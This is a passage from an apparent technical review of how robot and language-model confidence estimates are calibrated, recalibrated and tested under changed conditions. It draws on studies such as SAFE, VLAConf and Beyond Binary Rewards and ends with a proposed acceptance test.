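The Brier score falls to 0.15, and this time the whole improvement is in resolution. The camera also changes when the robot asks for help. If the robot asks whenever its estimate is below 50%, then with the map alone it never asks and fails 30 times. With the camera it asks before 40 grasps and fails on only six of the others, but it would have managed 16 of those 40 without help.

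A real robot must first produce a raw confidence estimate, which can then be recalibrated. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, derived one from networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Many of these networks divide a movement into parts, such as the gripper's position and whether it is open, and compute a probability for each possible setting of each part. The robot then carries out the most probable settings. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen settings just before the first movement and treated the average as the chance that the whole task would succeed.

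The experiments covered 22 combinations of a model and a set of tasks, with 500 simulated attempts at each. The table shows five of them. The average gap is the expected calibration error. The last column, calculated from the success rates, is the Brier score a model would get if it always gave its overall success rate on those tasks as its chance of success.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Average gap (points) | Brier score | Constant forecast |
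|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, varied objects | 88% | 6 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53% | 38 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, varied goals | 85% | 13 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| NORA, varied objects | 96% | 21 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, varied positions | 97% | 16 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

The constant forecast scores better in all 22 combinations. Nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but a few dozen trial runs would give a fair estimate, and that estimate would usually have been more useful than the model's confidence.

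Some models are also overconfident, while others are underconfident. On the long tasks, OpenVLA's confidence must have averaged about 90%, far above its success rate. UniVLA succeeded so often that it had almost no room to be overconfident, so nearly all of its 16-point gap is underconfidence. A general instruction to lower confidence would therefore improve calibration for some models and worsen it for others, as with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's learners.

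The scores are poor partly because the raw probabilities are about the next movement, not the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving an empty gripper. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random on the way, the model will split its probability between the two, although neither affects the outcome. Conversely, after a robot knocks over a bottle, the model may give its next movement a very high probability even though the task can no longer succeed. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse.

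Zollo and Zemel tested two corrections. The first builds on Platt scaling, a 1999 method that fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to past confidences and outcomes. They fitted a separate curve to each part of the movement because the average gap for some parts was up to twice as large as for others. They fitted the curves on 100 attempts, tested them on the other 400, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Separate curves reduced the average gap by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single curve. Unlike a single rising curve, they can also change which attempts get the higher confidence, so they could in principle improve resolution.

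The second correction averages the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The robot still acts on the original wording. For OpenVLA on one set of tasks, this reduced the average gap from 8.8 points to 5.3, but the Brier score fell only from 0.150 to 0.145. Always stating the success rate would have scored 0.142.

All of these attempts were in simulation, with models that developers had already tuned to the same sets of tasks. Zollo and Zemel warn that their results don't show that the models are safe or trustworthy on real robots.

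### Separate failure predictors

Another design ignores the policy's stated confidence and trains a second, smaller network to predict failure. In *SAFE* (2025), this network's input is the long list of numbers that the policy's last internal layer produces at every step. These numbers tended to fall in one region when an attempt was going wrong, even on different tasks. The second network learns to turn them into a failure score. For its training data, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, but they don't have to find the moment when it went wrong.

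*SAFE* evaluates its score by the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a successful one, which would be 50% for guessing. In simulation, on tasks from the training data, the better version of *SAFE* averaged 82%. Scores based on action probabilities averaged at most 56% where they were available. A much simpler method, which compares the internal numbers with the most similar ones from past attempts, averaged 81%. On familiar tasks, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the internal numbers rather than from the design of the second network.

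A score can rank attempts well without being a probability. One version of *SAFE* adds up its output during an attempt, so its score can only rise. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore replaced its training method before measuring calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests calibration by checking whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. A robot that predicts a 90% and 95% chance of success on two tasks where it succeeds 40% and 50% of the time would pass this test, because it ranks the tasks correctly.

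### Learning during the attempt

The usual way to train such a predictor is to adjust its estimate at every step towards the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead adjust each estimate towards the one at the next step, and only the last estimate towards the outcome. This method, called temporal-difference learning, has long been used to train programs to predict future rewards.

Suppose the predictor gives a 60% chance of success while the gripper is approaching a mug and 80% once the gripper has closed around it. Training moves the first estimate towards 80%, even if the robot later drops the mug. The 80% reflects many earlier attempts that reached the same point, so it is less affected by luck than the outcome of a single attempt.

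They tested this on recorded attempts by two real robot arms. The table gives Brier scores on tasks that were also in the training data.

| Predictor | WidowX arm | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average action probability, no training | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| Action probabilities, trained on outcomes | 0.301 | 0.237 |
| Action probabilities, trained step by step | 0.156 | 0.204 |
| Internal numbers, trained on outcomes | 0.169 | 0.220 |
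| Internal numbers, trained step by step | 0.096 | 0.150 |

The Franka data contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The untrained average of the action probabilities did worse. It also ranked failures above successes only 49% of the time, so no rescaling that kept this order could have made it useful. But a network that tracked how the probabilities changed over time scored 0.204, which shows that they contained some information about success that averaging lost.

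Training step by step is not always better. The table shows results for a network with a memory of earlier steps. With a simpler network that looked at one step at a time, the two training methods scored almost the same on both arms.

The equal numbers of successes and failures also mean that the Franka predictor's estimates need correcting when the arm's usual success rate isn't 50%. If the arm succeeds 90% of the time in ordinary work, the odds correction for the new base rate turns a 50% estimate into 90%. Without the correction, the robot would ask for help far too often.

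### Learning mainly from successes

Because failures can be hard to collect, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains most of its predictor on successful demonstrations. It gives each moment of each demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal numbers. The network's best prediction for a group of similar moments is the average of their lists, which is nearly zero when the group is large. An unusual moment has few others to average with, so its prediction stays large. The squared size of the prediction is on average proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of similar moments, so a large value means that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

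The network also receives the step number, because the same position can be normal early in a task and a bad sign later. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not after a lift. Huang and colleagues average the values over the attempt so far, then convert the average into a probability using a Platt curve fitted to a small set of successes and failures.

In simulation, always forecasting the overall success rate gave an average gap of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for this predictor. But the predictor rated failures as riskier than successes 88% of the time, while the constant forecast was no better than guessing. The predictor also had the better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094.

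The results on a real arm are weaker. Over 151 attempts at three tasks, the predictor's average Brier score was 0.16.

| Task | Successes | Predictor's Brier score | Always stating the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on real attempts. The last column, calculated from their counts, suggests a narrower conclusion. Predicting the overall success rate of 76% for all three tasks would have scored about 0.18, and the predictor did better than that. Within each task, however, it did no better than always predicting that task's actual success rate, which is known only afterward. It may have learned that towels are harder than cups without learning much about which towel attempts would fail.

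A confidence estimate can still be useful if it identifies the attempts where help would matter. In simulation, Huang and colleagues let a more capable policy take over briefly in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest. Those 30 handovers in 300 attempts raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes. When the attempts were chosen at random, 27 handovers added only three successes. But the researchers picked the riskiest attempts after seeing each one from start to finish, which a working robot can't do. More help was not always better, as the success rate was only 92% when 30% of attempts got help.

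### Setting an alarm

Many systems turn a failure score into an alarm that stops the robot or calls a person. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual method. Engineers take a set of successful attempts held out from training and find a limit that their scores rarely cross. The limit changes over the course of an attempt because scores normally do. If the engineers choose a false-alarm rate of 10% and new attempts resemble the old ones, at most about 10% of successful attempts will set off the alarm.

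Even at this rate, an alarm can be right much less than 90% of the time. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90 of 100 attempts, and the detector raises a false alarm on nine of those successes and catches seven of the ten failures. Only seven of the 16 alarms, or 44%, are genuine. The method doesn't control how many failures the detector catches, so the engineers have to measure that separately.

An alarm can also seem better than it is if failed attempts last longer than successful ones. In some simulators, a successful attempt ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one runs until the time limit, so an alarm can score well by treating any long attempt as a failure. To guard against this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared rankings using only the steps up to the length of the shortest attempt at each task.

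### Retraining the policy itself

*CalVLA* (2026) retrains the policy so that its action probabilities reflect whether past attempts succeeded, instead of adding a recalibration map or a second network. A robot could then use those probabilities as its confidence. But the tests measure how often the robot succeeds and how well its confidence separates successes from failures, which the paper notes is different from calibration. A recalibration map might therefore still be necessary.

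Unlike a map or a separate predictor, retraining also changes how the robot moves. The robot's confidence could appear to improve partly because different attempts fail, so the engineers need to test it on new attempts by the retrained policy.

### Learning from people when to act alone

An older line of research used people's reactions, instead of success and failure, to teach robots when they need a person. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can, in each situation, leave the action to a person, ask for approval first, act while a person watches, or act alone. The robot learns from the person's approvals, refusals and takeovers, and from the absence of a takeover while the person watches.

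The robot estimates how likely each reaction is in each situation and chooses the way of working that it expects to burden the person least. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door. Asking the person takes a minute of her time, plus two minutes to open the door for the robot if she refuses. Having her watch takes half a minute, plus six minutes if she has to take over. If she objects with probability p, asking takes 1 + 2p minutes on average and watching takes 0.5 + 6p. The two are equal when p is 12.5%, so the robot should ask when an objection is more likely than that and otherwise let her watch.

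The robot can't learn how people react to a way of working it has never tried, so it sometimes tries a new one. If the current rules don't allow the new way, a person must give permission first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

In a simulated campus delivery, the robot asked for approval before 46% of its actions on the first run. By the 150th run, it no longer asked, left 12.5% of actions to a person and did the rest alone. It needed about 275 reactions to learn a single route and about 375 to learn deliveries across the campus. In a simulation of a car passing an obstacle, the car needed fewer than 60 reactions to choose the best way of working in almost 90% of situations.

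A sensible person's reactions may look random to the robot if it lacks the information she uses. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that records only whether a door is closed, and it gets approval half the time. Once it also records the door's size, it finds that the person always approves light doors and never heavy ones. Like the camera in the grasping example, the extra information lets the robot distinguish cases that used to look the same.

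Their system looks for such gaps automatically. If reactions are still unpredictable after at least 30 similar encounters, it checks which unused sensor readings correlate with approval or refusal. It then trains a new predictor with the most promising reading and keeps that predictor only if it does better on reactions set aside for testing. In simulated deliveries to random rooms, this system learned to choose the best way of working in nearly all situations, while one that couldn't add information barely improved.

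Neither system directly learns the chance of success, because a person can refuse an action that would have worked or approve one that fails. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that their robot is only as competent as the person believes it to be. When a person refuses an action, nobody sees whether it would have worked, so someone who wrongly distrusts the robot with heavy doors will never see evidence that she is wrong.

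Recent studies also give reason to doubt that people react consistently and correctly. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own movement only 52% to 70% of the time. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, before intervening. A robot trained on such reactions may learn to predict when it will look stuck and miss the mistakes it makes at full speed. It would be safer to record people's reactions and task results separately, and to use only the results for calibration.

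### Costs that weather forecasters don't have

A weather forecaster gets an outcome to learn from every day without extra work, but a robot has to run trials, which take time. Zollo and Zemel's 22 tests used 11,000 simulated attempts. If each real attempt took two minutes, including putting the objects back, that many would take one robot about 370 hours, or nine working weeks. Zollo and Zemel give the time required as a reason for staying in simulation.

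Failures are especially scarce for good robots. *FailureSpot* (2026) collected 500 attempts from each of three policies, whose success rates were 81%, 61% and 54%. The best policy provided only 93 failures to learn from, compared with 231 for the worst. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time would provide about five in 500 attempts.

A robot's failed attempts can also do damage. A forecaster can learn from a storm she failed to predict without having caused it, but a robot that has to fail 50 times at grasping a wine glass may break 50 glasses. Engineers can have the robot practise with plastic cups or in simulation, but then they have to check that the correction to its predictions still holds for glass. They can also stop attempts that look dangerous, but then they don't find out whether those attempts would have succeeded, which is the feedback the robot most needs.

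Finally, a robot's policy often changes after calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on the design of *SAFE*, keeps the policy fixed while training, calibrating and testing its failure predictor, but in practice engineers want to improve the policy. Suppose an update raises the grasping robot's success rate from 70% to 85%, but its calibration map still converts a prediction of 90% to 70%. If the robot asks for help when the converted prediction is below 75%, it will keep asking before every grasp. A 15-point change would reach two standard errors after about 37 new attempts, but a smaller change would take many more.

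Even using the predictor can change the policy. In simulation, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had a robot choose, from several possible movements, the one with the highest predicted chance of success, which raised OpenVLA's success rate by 15%. However, the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually somewhat too high, because an overestimate is more likely to come out highest. A predictor that was calibrated before it was used to choose movements may therefore become overconfident afterwards. The engineers should record which version of the policy made each attempt, and test the predictor again in the role it will have.

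## Testing robot self-assessment under changed conditions

A correction that works in one setting can be badly wrong in another. The grasping robot succeeded on only 70% of the grasps it gave a 90% chance, so its recalibration map turns 90% into 70%. If its owner moves it to a room where shadows hide the edges of the mugs, it might succeed on only 40% of the grasps it gives a 90% chance. The map would still turn 90% into 70%, which would be 30 points too high.

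The old correction still helps in the new room, where it gives a Brier score of 0.33, against 0.49 for the uncorrected 90%. But always estimating 50% would do better, scoring 0.25. If the robot asks for help only when its estimate is below 50%, it will attempt all of these grasps and fail on 60 out of 100. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gave an early large-scale demonstration that classifiers calibrated on familiar data can become poorly calibrated when the data change.

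A few new outcomes would reveal the error. The table gives a rule for rejecting the corrected 70% figure, how often the rule would reject that figure when it is still correct, and how often it would detect a fall to 40%.

| Fresh attempts | Reject 70% if successes are at most | Wrong rejections if 70% is right | Detections if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 5% | 87% |
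| 30 | 16 | 4% | 95% |

The engineers need more attempts to measure the robot's new success rate than to learn that the old one is wrong. After 20 attempts, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. They need nearly 100 attempts to estimate the new rate to within about ten points either way.

### Four predictions from the human experiments

The experiments on people suggest how a robot's estimates should respond to feedback and to a change of setting.

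| Finding in people | Prediction for machines | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gains carry over only partly to new topics and tasks | Estimates get worse on new tasks and in new surroundings | Supported for robots, mixed for language models |
| Learning to be cautious on hard questions causes underconfidence on easy ones | A correction from hard tasks makes estimates too low on easy ones | Untested |
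| The first feedback brings most of the gain | A few outcomes do most of the correcting | Untested |
| Calibration feedback doesn't improve discrimination | Better-calibrated estimates are no better at separating successes from failures | Contradicted, except for simple recalibration |

### New tasks

*SAFE* tested whether a failure detector works on tasks it was not trained on. The researchers randomly set aside three of ten or one of four tasks in simulation, and three of 13 on a real Franka arm. The real tasks included closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. The table gives the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a successful one.

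| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, one step at a time | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, with memory | 82% | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| Comparison with similar past attempts | 81% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

The simpler version of *SAFE* lost three points on new tasks in simulation but 23 on the real arm. The researchers suggest that failures on the real arm had less in common because the tasks were more varied. The simpler version's four-point lead over the comparison with past attempts is also uncertain, because results on new tasks varied by five or six points depending on which three tasks the researchers set aside.

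These figures measure discrimination, not calibration. An alarm also depends on the level of the scores, which did not carry over reliably to new tasks either. The researchers set the alarm's limit using successful attempts at familiar tasks, then counted false alarms on new tasks. In three of five tests, the false-alarm rate was higher than the rate they had chosen.

### New surroundings

*SAFECAST* also changed the robot's surroundings, with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and new starting positions. It compared *SAFE*'s original method with one that adds altered attempts to the data used to train the detector and set its limit. Some of these attempts, for example, had a plush toy near the target, or used the instruction "grab the cube" instead of "pick up the cube".

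The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures caught; the best possible score is 1. Each score is averaged over nine alarm settings, from very strict to very lenient.

| Robot policy | Always raising the alarm | Original method | With altered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
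| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Altered attempts helped every time. However, on the real arm running π0, both methods scored worse than an alarm that goes off on every attempt. About 58% of those attempts failed, so a constant alarm would catch every failure and be right about 58% of the time, for an F1 of 0.73. Such an alarm would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows that the original detector must have missed many failures.

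The gain may not come from variety alone, because the altered attempts also gave the detector more failures to learn from. In the simulated π0 test, adding them expanded the training set only from 452 attempts to 539, but nearly doubled the number of failures, from 16 to 31. A fairer comparison would add the same number of failures from unaltered attempts.

Varying both the scene and the wording worked better than varying the scene alone, with a best F1 of 0.96 compared with 0.92 for OpenVLA in simulation. Mixed practice might help people too, but no one has yet tested this. *SAFECAST* warns that the detector may still do badly when the surroundings change in ways its training did not cover.

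Huang and colleagues tested two policies in simulation under many separate changes. The table's first row gives success rates on the ordinary tasks, and each other row gives them after one kind of change.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 91% |
| Lighting | 35% | 96% |
| Background | 50% | 83% |
| Object layout | 50% | 80% |
| Wording of the instruction | 71% | 63% |
| Sensor noise | 17% | 21% |
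| Robot's starting position | 12% | 15% |
| Camera | 3% | 16% |

New lighting more than halved one policy's success rate but did not appear to lower the other's. An engineer who knows only that the lighting has changed therefore can't tell whether to lower the robot's estimates of its own success. She needs to see how the robot's policy performs under the new lighting.

Huang and colleagues refitted their predictor's final correction for each changed set of tasks, so their results don't show how well the original correction would have worked. Even after refitting, the estimates made before the robot's first movement contained almost no information about which attempts would succeed. Across the seven changes, these estimates had an average Brier score of 0.173 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.145 for π0.5. Using the overall success rate under each change as the estimate for every attempt would have scored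 0.173 and 0.143.

Halfway through an attempt, the scores were much better, at 0.033 and 0.041. But Huang and colleagues defined "halfway" in hindsight, as half the time a successful attempt took. Failed attempts usually run longer, so the predictor may have had more data from each one before giving its estimate. They acknowledge that their results at fixed points are retrospective. The same is true of their predictor's advantage over a constant forecast on the ordinary tasks.

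Refitting can also go wrong when there are few failures. On one set of changed tasks, π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time, and the refitted predictor had a Brier score of 0.034, the same as if it had predicted a 100% chance of success every time. If the researchers refitted it on about 50 attempts, as they did for the ordinary tasks, those attempts probably included only one or two failures.

### Two untested predictions

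None of the robot studies described here fits a correction on hard tasks and then applies it to easy ones. The human results suggest that this would make the robot underconfident. If the grasping robot applies its 70% estimate to sponges, which it picks up 95% of the time, the estimate will be 25 points too low. The robot may then ask for help it doesn't need, though it won't drop more sponges.

The error would be smaller if the robot's uncorrected confidence were higher for sponges. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's ratio of the rise in confidence to the rise in accuracy would measure this in a robot too. Huang and colleagues have suitable data from their real arm, which succeeded far more often with cups than with towels. They could fit the correction on towels, apply it to cups and compare the average estimate with the arm's actual success rate of 96%.

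The other untested prediction is that most of the improvement comes from the first feedback. For a correction that changes one number, this follows from arithmetic. In the new lighting, the old estimate is 30 points too high. An estimate based on 20 new attempts would typically be off by about nine points, and one based on 100 by about four. The first 20 outcomes would therefore remove about 21 points of error, and the next 80 only about five.

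That doesn't show how quickly a robot can learn which grasps will fail, since it may need many examples of each kind of failure. To find out, researchers would have to train the same predictor on 20, 50, 100 and 500 attempts and test each version on the same set of new attempts. The robot studies described here either report results for only one amount of data or change the kind of data along with the amount.

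### Calibration with and without discrimination

Simple recalibration of a robot's estimates has the same limitation as showing people a calibration table. Huang and colleagues recalibrated the confidence estimates that Zollo and Zemel obtain by averaging over reworded instructions. Halfway through each attempt at the ordinary tasks, the average gap between confidence and success was only three percentage points. But the estimates were well calibrated because they were nearly constant, and their Brier score was 0.165, barely better than the 0.167 from always stating the success rate for each set of tasks.

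Training on outcomes can improve both calibration and discrimination. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model answers a question, then assesses how likely its answer is to be right and states that probability. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated probability.

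At first sight, this might encourage the model to give answers it knows are wrong, since it could then state 0% and avoid any penalty. But suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer. With the Brier penalty alone, the 60% answer would score −0.24 and a deliberately wrong answer would score zero.

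Not every strictly proper score works in this formula. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would again be better. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring only the stated confidence in an answer the model has already given, so the model can't gain by changing its answer.

Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs so that the model would have good reason to be unsure. Then they tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

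| Training | Average gap, trained task (points) | Average gap, other tasks (points) | Discrimination, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 40 | 54% |
| Reward for right answers only | 37 | 46 | 50% |
| Same, plus a separate confidence model | 7 | 24 | 58% |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 3 | 21 | 68% |

The model trained with the combined reward discriminated better than the untrained model on both the trained task (69% against 54%) and the other tasks. This contradicts the prediction that training would improve only calibration. Instructions helped less than the combined reward. When the researchers asked the model trained only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty, its average gap on the other tasks fell from 46 points to 39.

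Some of the gain in calibration carried over to new tasks, as it often does in people. The average gap on new tasks was 21 points, about half the untrained model's but seven times the gap on the trained task. Damani and colleagues say that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high. On these tasks, their model's probabilities for different answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%, though only one answer could be right.

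### Transfer in other language models

Other methods give conflicting results. Some support the idea that calibration carries over best between similar tasks:

- *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) calibrated a model's confidence in conversations on trivia. Moving to science questions and another set of factual questions made little difference.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that improvements carried over between datasets that call for similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

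However, the similarity between tasks doesn't fully explain whether calibration carries over. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, a very different task. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), the best method on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions, though both test factual knowledge. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on mathematics gave lower calibration error on graduate-level science and trivia than the best similar method, but the estimates were still some way from perfect calibration.

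Even the favourable results are only weak evidence about robots, because they come from answering questions, where lighting doesn't matter and a wrong answer doesn't change the next question. A robot may misread the scene when the lighting changes, and a bad movement can knock over the mug it is trying to grasp. The robot then has to estimate its chance of success in a situation that its own mistake created.

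*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) studies programs that take several steps to complete a task, which is closer to a robot's work. Its confidence predictor was trained on seven question sets and tested on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The average gap was 12 points, compared with 14 to 17 for predictors trained directly on GAIA. Broad training therefore helped more than a small amount of training on the right task. But the programs worked on a computer, so the test did not cover physical failures such as a part slipping or breaking.

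Damani and colleagues' reward formula can also be applied to tasks other than text. A robot could choose between two grasps, state its chance of success and be rewarded by the same formula. Collecting enough outcomes would be difficult, since 20,000 grasps at two minutes each would take one robot about 17 working weeks. Training in simulation would be much quicker, but moving to a real arm would also change the conditions.

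### Detecting unfamiliar input

A robot may notice a change before anything goes wrong by comparing its sensor readings with its training data, but an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily one where it is likely to fail. *SAFE* also tested two methods, RND and LogpZO, that learn what the policy's internal numbers usually look like. The researchers trained one copy of each method on successes and another on failures, then checked whether a new attempt looked more like the successes or the failures. On new tasks with the real arm, the two methods rated a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 46% and 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

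New tasks look unfamiliar whether the robot is succeeding or failing, which probably explains this result. In the lighting tests, a detector of unfamiliar images could likewise correctly report new lighting for both of Huang and colleagues' policies, although one succeeded 35% of the time and the other 96%.

Looking for signs of trouble in the robot's behaviour may work better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent. This can catch a robot that hesitates between two ways round an obstacle. Sentinel also uses a model that can interpret video to check whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that has stopped moving. To build the monitor, engineers need only a set of successful attempts and a description of the task.

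A detector of unfamiliar input is still useful for deciding when to test. If it detects new lighting, the robot can stop relying on the old correction and ask a person to watch its next 20 attempts. The outcomes can show whether the robot's estimates need to change.

### Comparing people and robots directly

None of the studies described here gives people and robots the same feedback and then compares their calibration. *SAFE* comes closest. It compares the time its detector raised an alarm with the time a person thought the robot needed help. The detector often raised the alarm first. For one policy in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step.

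This doesn't show that the detector was better than a person at predicting failure. The person watched videos only of failed attempts and, as instructed, marked some failures a few seconds after the robot got stuck. Nobody asked the person for a probability. An alarm at the first step may also mean only that the detector recognized a task the policy often fails.

Researchers could directly compare people with the robot's predictor by showing both the same opening seconds of successful and failed attempts. Both would estimate each attempt's chance of success, receive the same table of results and then judge attempts in new lighting. The researchers could then compare how much each had improved and how much of that improvement remained in the new lighting.

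After changing a robot's predictor, engineers can run it again on every stored attempt, whereas a person who judges the same questions twice may remember the answers. But a stored attempt records only what happened after the movements the robot made. If a new policy would have moved the robot differently, engineers can't tell from the log whether it would have succeeded.

Software can also train on millions of cases, but the real robots in these studies had far fewer. *SAFE* recorded 780 attempts by a real arm, and Huang and colleagues recorded 151. By comparison, each person in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longer experiment made 2,200 judgments. Robots may show narrow transfer partly because they have had so little varied experience.

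People have an advantage over the detectors described here because they can reason about why a situation is new. Before the first failure, a person who sees glare on a mug can guess that the robot will misjudge its edge, that a matt sponge will cause less trouble, and that closing the blind may solve the problem. The detectors can learn that certain internal numbers often precede failures, but they don't identify the window as the cause. But people don't always reason this way. The engineering students who learned to widen their ranges on general knowledge questions did not clearly do so on questions about petroleum.

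### An acceptance test for a new setting

This test is for a robot that acts alone when its corrected estimate is at least 50% and asks for help otherwise. The numbers are for grasps with a corrected estimate of 70%. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Fix the terms.** Before the first attempt, write down what counts as success and which versions of the policy and correction the robot is using. Don't change either during the test.

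2. **Have a person watch every attempt.** The robot should state its estimate before moving. If the person has to step in, count the attempt as a failure, since the robot couldn't safely finish it alone.

3. **Vary the attempts.** Choose the objects, positions and times of day at random from those the robot will meet in its work.

4. **Make 20 attempts and stop at the tenth failure.** If the robot reaches ten failures, reject the 70%. This catches a fall to 40% in 87% of cases, usually before the twentieth attempt, but it catches a fall to 55% only about 41% of the time.

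5. **If the robot passes, continue to 100 attempts.** Reject the 70% if 62 or fewer succeed. This catches a fall to 60% about 70% of the time. Together, the two checks wrongly reject a correct 70% in at most about one case in ten.

6. **If the robot fails either check, refit the correction.** Use about 100 outcomes from the new setting, including those already collected, and then repeat the test on new attempts. Until it passes, the robot should ask for help before every grasp.

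7. **Check discrimination.** Include attempts with high and low estimates, and compare the robot's Brier score with the score from always stating its success rate in the new setting. If the robot does no better, use the success rate.

8. **Test the alarm separately.** *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* sets the limit for each task so that 90% of the attempts used for calibration stay below it. On other attempts, it measures the share of failures that set off the alarm, the share of successes that don't, and how early the alarm sounds. With 30 failures, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so don't rely on small differences.

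9. **Keep checking after the robot starts work.** Record every outcome, and have a person supervise a random tenth of the grasps the robot would have declined, so that estimates that are too low also come to light. Repeat the first 20 attempts whenever someone changes the lighting, the camera or the policy, or when the robot detects unfamiliar input.
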